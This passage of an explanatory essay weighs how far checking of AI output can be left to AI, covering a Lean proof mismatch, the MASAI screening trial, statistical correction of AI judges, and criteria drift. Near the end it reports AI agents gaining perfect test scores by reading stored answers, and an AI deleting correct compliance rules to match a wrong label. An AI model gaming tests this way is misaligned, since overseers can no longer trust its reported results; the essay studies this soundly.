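Bastounis and colleagues found mismatches of this type in a much more important case. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid motion, together with a Lean proof. One estimate in the written paper requires four additional derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five and so proves something weaker. For another estimate, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument. The researchers say the Lean proof can't show that the written proof is right, though they don't claim that the written proof is wrong.

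According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem. OpenAI replied that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. Someone who only needs to know whether the theorem is true can rely on the Lean version, but a mathematician who wants to reuse the estimate with four derivatives can't, because nothing has confirmed that estimate.

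Bastounis and colleagues also prove that, in general, no computer program can guarantee a faithful translation from ordinary language into a formal one. The proof covers every possible text, including ambiguous ones, so it doesn't mean that AI will usually mistranslate a normal paper. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to look for discrepancies, it found the missing derivative in under four minutes. AI can evidently help with this check too, but it gives no certificate that its answer is correct, so a person has to compare the two passages.

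### When time shows who was right

A mammogram reading can't be proved correct when it is made, but a missed cancer is usually discovered eventually. This allowed researchers in Sweden to test how much of the checking they could hand to AI. In the MASAI trial, they randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two ways of reading their scans. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan, as is standard in Europe. In the other group, software scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and the places the software marked as suspicious.

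The number of readings fell by 44%. The trial's most important test was the number of interval cancers, which are those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. Gommers and colleagues reported these in *The Lancet* in January 2026:

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
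| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new method if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, and the result narrowly met that test. The trial is therefore good evidence that the AI method is not much worse on this measure, but it doesn't show that the method prevents interval cancers.

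Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the additional cancers would probably not have been diagnosed before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm. It would take much longer than two years to learn which cancers were harmless.

The researchers could test delegation here because they could later learn which of the women cleared by the screening had cancer. If a radiologist misses a tumour, the woman may find a lump a year later, and the health system records the diagnosis whatever the software's score was. The researchers also had a good comparison, because the old method ran alongside the new one on similar women.

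Nothing comparable happens when the invented employer rejects a good applicant. The employer could copy part of the design by randomly assigning vacancies to the filter or to recruiters, then comparing how well the new employees do after a year. This would show which method finds better employees, but not how many good applicants each turned away. The comparison would also depend on managers' opinions of their staff, which are less clear-cut than a cancer diagnosis.

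MASAI also kept the last human check. At least one radiologist read every scan, so the trial is evidence about replacing the second reader in most cases. Researchers would have to test separately what happens when nobody reads the low-risk scans. The first women joined in 2021 and the cancer results came out almost five years later, so a hospital that buys newer software has to assume that it performs at least as well as the version tested.

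### Correcting an AI checker's count

Merit and relevance can't be formally proved, and often no later outcome settles them. The best available standard is the judgement of people who read carefully. They can't read everything, but they can measure how often an AI checker is wrong on a sample and use that to correct the checker's count for the rest.

Suppose an AI checker examines the filter's verdicts and flags those it considers wrong. Its detection rate is the share of wrong verdicts that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of correct verdicts that it flags by mistake. The flags come from both groups:

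flagged share = detection rate × true error rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true error rate)

Solving for the true error rate gives

true error rate = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, refer to this correction as the Rogan–Gladen estimator. If the checker flags 8% of verdicts, detects 80% of errors and has a false-alarm rate of 5%, the true error rate is 0.03 / 0.75, or 4%. If the false-alarm rate is 7%, it is 0.01 / 0.73, or about 1.4%. For 10,000 verdicts, this means:

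| False-alarm rate | Wrong verdicts | Correctly flagged | Flagged by mistake | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 400 | 320 | 480 | 800 |
| 7% | 137 | 110 | 690 | 800 |

The employer sees 800 flags whether its filter makes 400 mistakes or 137. The number of mistakes depends on a difference of two percentage points that only people can measure.

Measuring the checker's error rates takes many human labels. Suppose recruiters confirm that 200 verdicts are correct, and the checker flags 10 of them. The estimated false-alarm rate is 5%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 9%. The filter's error rate could then be anything from zero to about 7%. With a false-alarm rate near 9%, the formula gives a negative number of errors. Shen and colleagues warn that estimates can drift to implausible values when human labels are scarce.

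With more labels, the employer may not need the checker's count. Suppose recruiters read 1,900 randomly chosen verdicts and find 76 wrong ones. Counting these gives an error rate of 4%, plus or minus 0.9 percentage points. If the employer instead uses the 1,900 labels to estimate the checker's two rates and then applies the formula, the margin grows to about 1.4 points, so the correction makes the estimate less precise. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) work out how good a checker must be before this kind of correction beats human labels alone. In their experiments, even the methods that worked did noticeably worse than they would have with the checker's exact error rates.

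A better method starts from the human count and uses the checker only to adjust for luck in the sampling. If the checker flags 9% of the verdicts in the recruiters' sample but 8% of all verdicts, the sample probably contains slightly too many errors, and the employer can lower its estimate. With the checker in this example, the employer would need about 29% fewer labels for the same precision, 1,900 instead of about 2,700.

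Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (2024) that if an AI judge is no more accurate than the system it judges, no correction method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

Counting the mistakes helps explain why. Any error the checker misses counts as a mistake for both the filter and the checker, so the difference between their totals depends only on the errors the checker catches and the false alarms it raises. If the checker makes at least as many mistakes as the filter, it must raise at least as many false alarms as it catches errors, so at least half of its flags are wrong. In the example, 480 of the 800 flags are false alarms.

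A checker that is much better than the filter can save far more human labelling. If it detected 95% of errors and had a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, the employer would need only about a sixth as many human labels. An organisation can therefore check an old or cheap system with few labels by using a stronger model as the judge. It can't do this for the most capable system available, because there is no stronger model to use.

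The checker's error rates can also change even if the checker stays the same. Suppose its false-alarm rate is 4% for applicants with ordinary careers and 14% for those with unusual ones. If one in ten applicants has an unusual career, the overall false-alarm rate is 5%. If a recession raises that share to three in ten, the rate becomes 7%. The filter still gets 4% of verdicts wrong, but the checker now flags 9.9% of all verdicts. An employer that still corrected for a 5% false-alarm rate would report that the filter gets 6.6% wrong.

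Shen and colleagues reduce this problem by grouping items according to how confident the judge is and estimating error rates separately for each group. In their tests, this reduced the mean squared error of the estimate by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative. But the employer needs human labels for every group, and new ones whenever the applicants or the software change.

### When people change their minds about what is good

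Calibration assumes that the people who provide the labels know what they are looking for. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, a 2024 study, Shankar and colleagues looked at nine developers who used a tool to set up AI checks for a language model's output. The developers wrote criteria and graded examples, and the tool looked for checks that agreed with their grades. They needed criteria to grade the examples, but grading also changed their criteria, which the researchers called criteria drift. The developers added criteria when they saw new types of mistakes, and reinterpreted existing ones.

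The study was small and doesn't show how much grades typically change, but something similar could easily happen at the invented employer. Suppose a recruiter labels 300 applications to calibrate an AI checker, and starts by marking everyone with a two-year career break as unsuitable. At number 150, she reads about someone who spent the break running a food bank with 40 volunteers, and decides that a break can be a strength. Her earlier labels for people with career breaks no longer reflect what she thinks. A checker that matches those labels will score well on calibration and keep rejecting people she would now interview.

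She can relabel the earlier applications only because she was still reading. If the employer had handed over the last check after the first 149, the rule against career breaks would have stayed in place, and every test against her labels would have confirmed it. People who read a sample are therefore still working out what the employer wants, as well as measuring the checker's accuracy.

The recruiter may have changed her mind for a bad reason, becoming more lenient because she was tired or because the previous ten applications were poor. It is also unfair to hold applicant 20 and applicant 220 to different standards for the same job. One reasonable compromise is to keep the criteria fixed while a vacancy is open, then revise them before the next one and relabel some old applications to see what has changed.

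Errors in the labels cause a more ordinary problem. In the legal-review systems Wahi describes, software that loaded the human reviewers' decisions reversed some of them by mistake. The AI meant to improve the system's instructions then deleted correct compliance rules to match a wrong label.

For a separate test of code quality, Wahi wanted expert scores for 54 software directories, but senior engineers had scored only 15. He used a model tuned on those scores to produce the other 39. He acknowledges that this puts an AI in the position his paper argues against, but says the alternative was no test. Organisations that are short of reviewers will often face the same choice. If they also use a model to fill the gap, a report that their AI "agrees with experts" may partly mean that it agrees with another AI.

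### Does every checker need a checker?

One general argument against ever leaving the last check to AI is that an AI checker can be wrong, so somebody has to check it. If another AI does that, it needs checking too, and so on, so only a person can end the chain. This is why Naito thinks AI checkers don't remove the human limit on review. He adds that a person who relies on an unverified checker certifies something nobody has reviewed.

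People can be wrong too. Testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands, and referees let through the 96 errors that Axiom Math reported. Neither group was a reliable final check. If every fallible checker needs another one, a human reviewer needs a second reviewer, who needs a third, and so on. Even if people are better than AI at a particular task, this argument gives no reason to stop at them, because it relies only on a checker being able to make mistakes.

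In practice, organisations stop checking when they think the remaining risk is small enough. With a proof checker such as Lean, they stop early because, although its core program could contain a bug, the effort of inspecting it doesn't grow with the number of theorems. Naito's argument leaves out fields that have proof checkers.

Elsewhere, the organisation needs to decide what failure rate it can accept and know roughly how often the last checker fails. The MASAI researchers, for example, specified in advance how many additional interval cancers would be too many, then counted how many occurred. They compared the AI method with two radiologists, who also make mistakes, so they did not need it to be perfect.

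This reply fails if the measurement is unreliable. Wahi reports that some AI agents got perfect scores by reading stored answers, when they could solve only 68% of the cases. To catch this, he added test cases that agents could pass only by cheating, so that a perfect score would reveal it. He also used an AI to grade proposed changes, and admits that it can have the same faults as any other AI judge. Mechanical rules limit the damage it can do but don't make its judgement sound. A final check by AI is only as trustworthy as the evidence about its mistakes, and for judgements such as merit, that evidence still comes from people.

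How much human work this takes depends on the error rate the organisation will tolerate. Suppose the employer accepts 0.2% after the last AI check. By the rule of three, 1,500 random checks that find no errors are enough to support that rate, and they take about 125 hours. The number of checks stays the same if applications triple. On this view, Naito is wrong that verifying the checker brings back the limit on how much people can check.

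But Naito also argues that in fields where mistakes do severe harm, the number of failures matters, not the rate. If the employer can accept at most 100 wrong verdicts a month, it needs the same 1,500 clean checks at 50,000 applications. At 150,000 applications it needs 4,500 checks, which take 375 hours. At 450,000 it needs 13,500, which take 1,125 hours, but its recruiters have only 600.

A fixed error rate may be defensible for a hiring filter, because an applicant's chance of wrongful rejection doesn't rise when more people apply. But customers of a company whose AI agents can delete their databases may tolerate one such loss a year, and they won't accept ten just because the agents now do ten times as much work.
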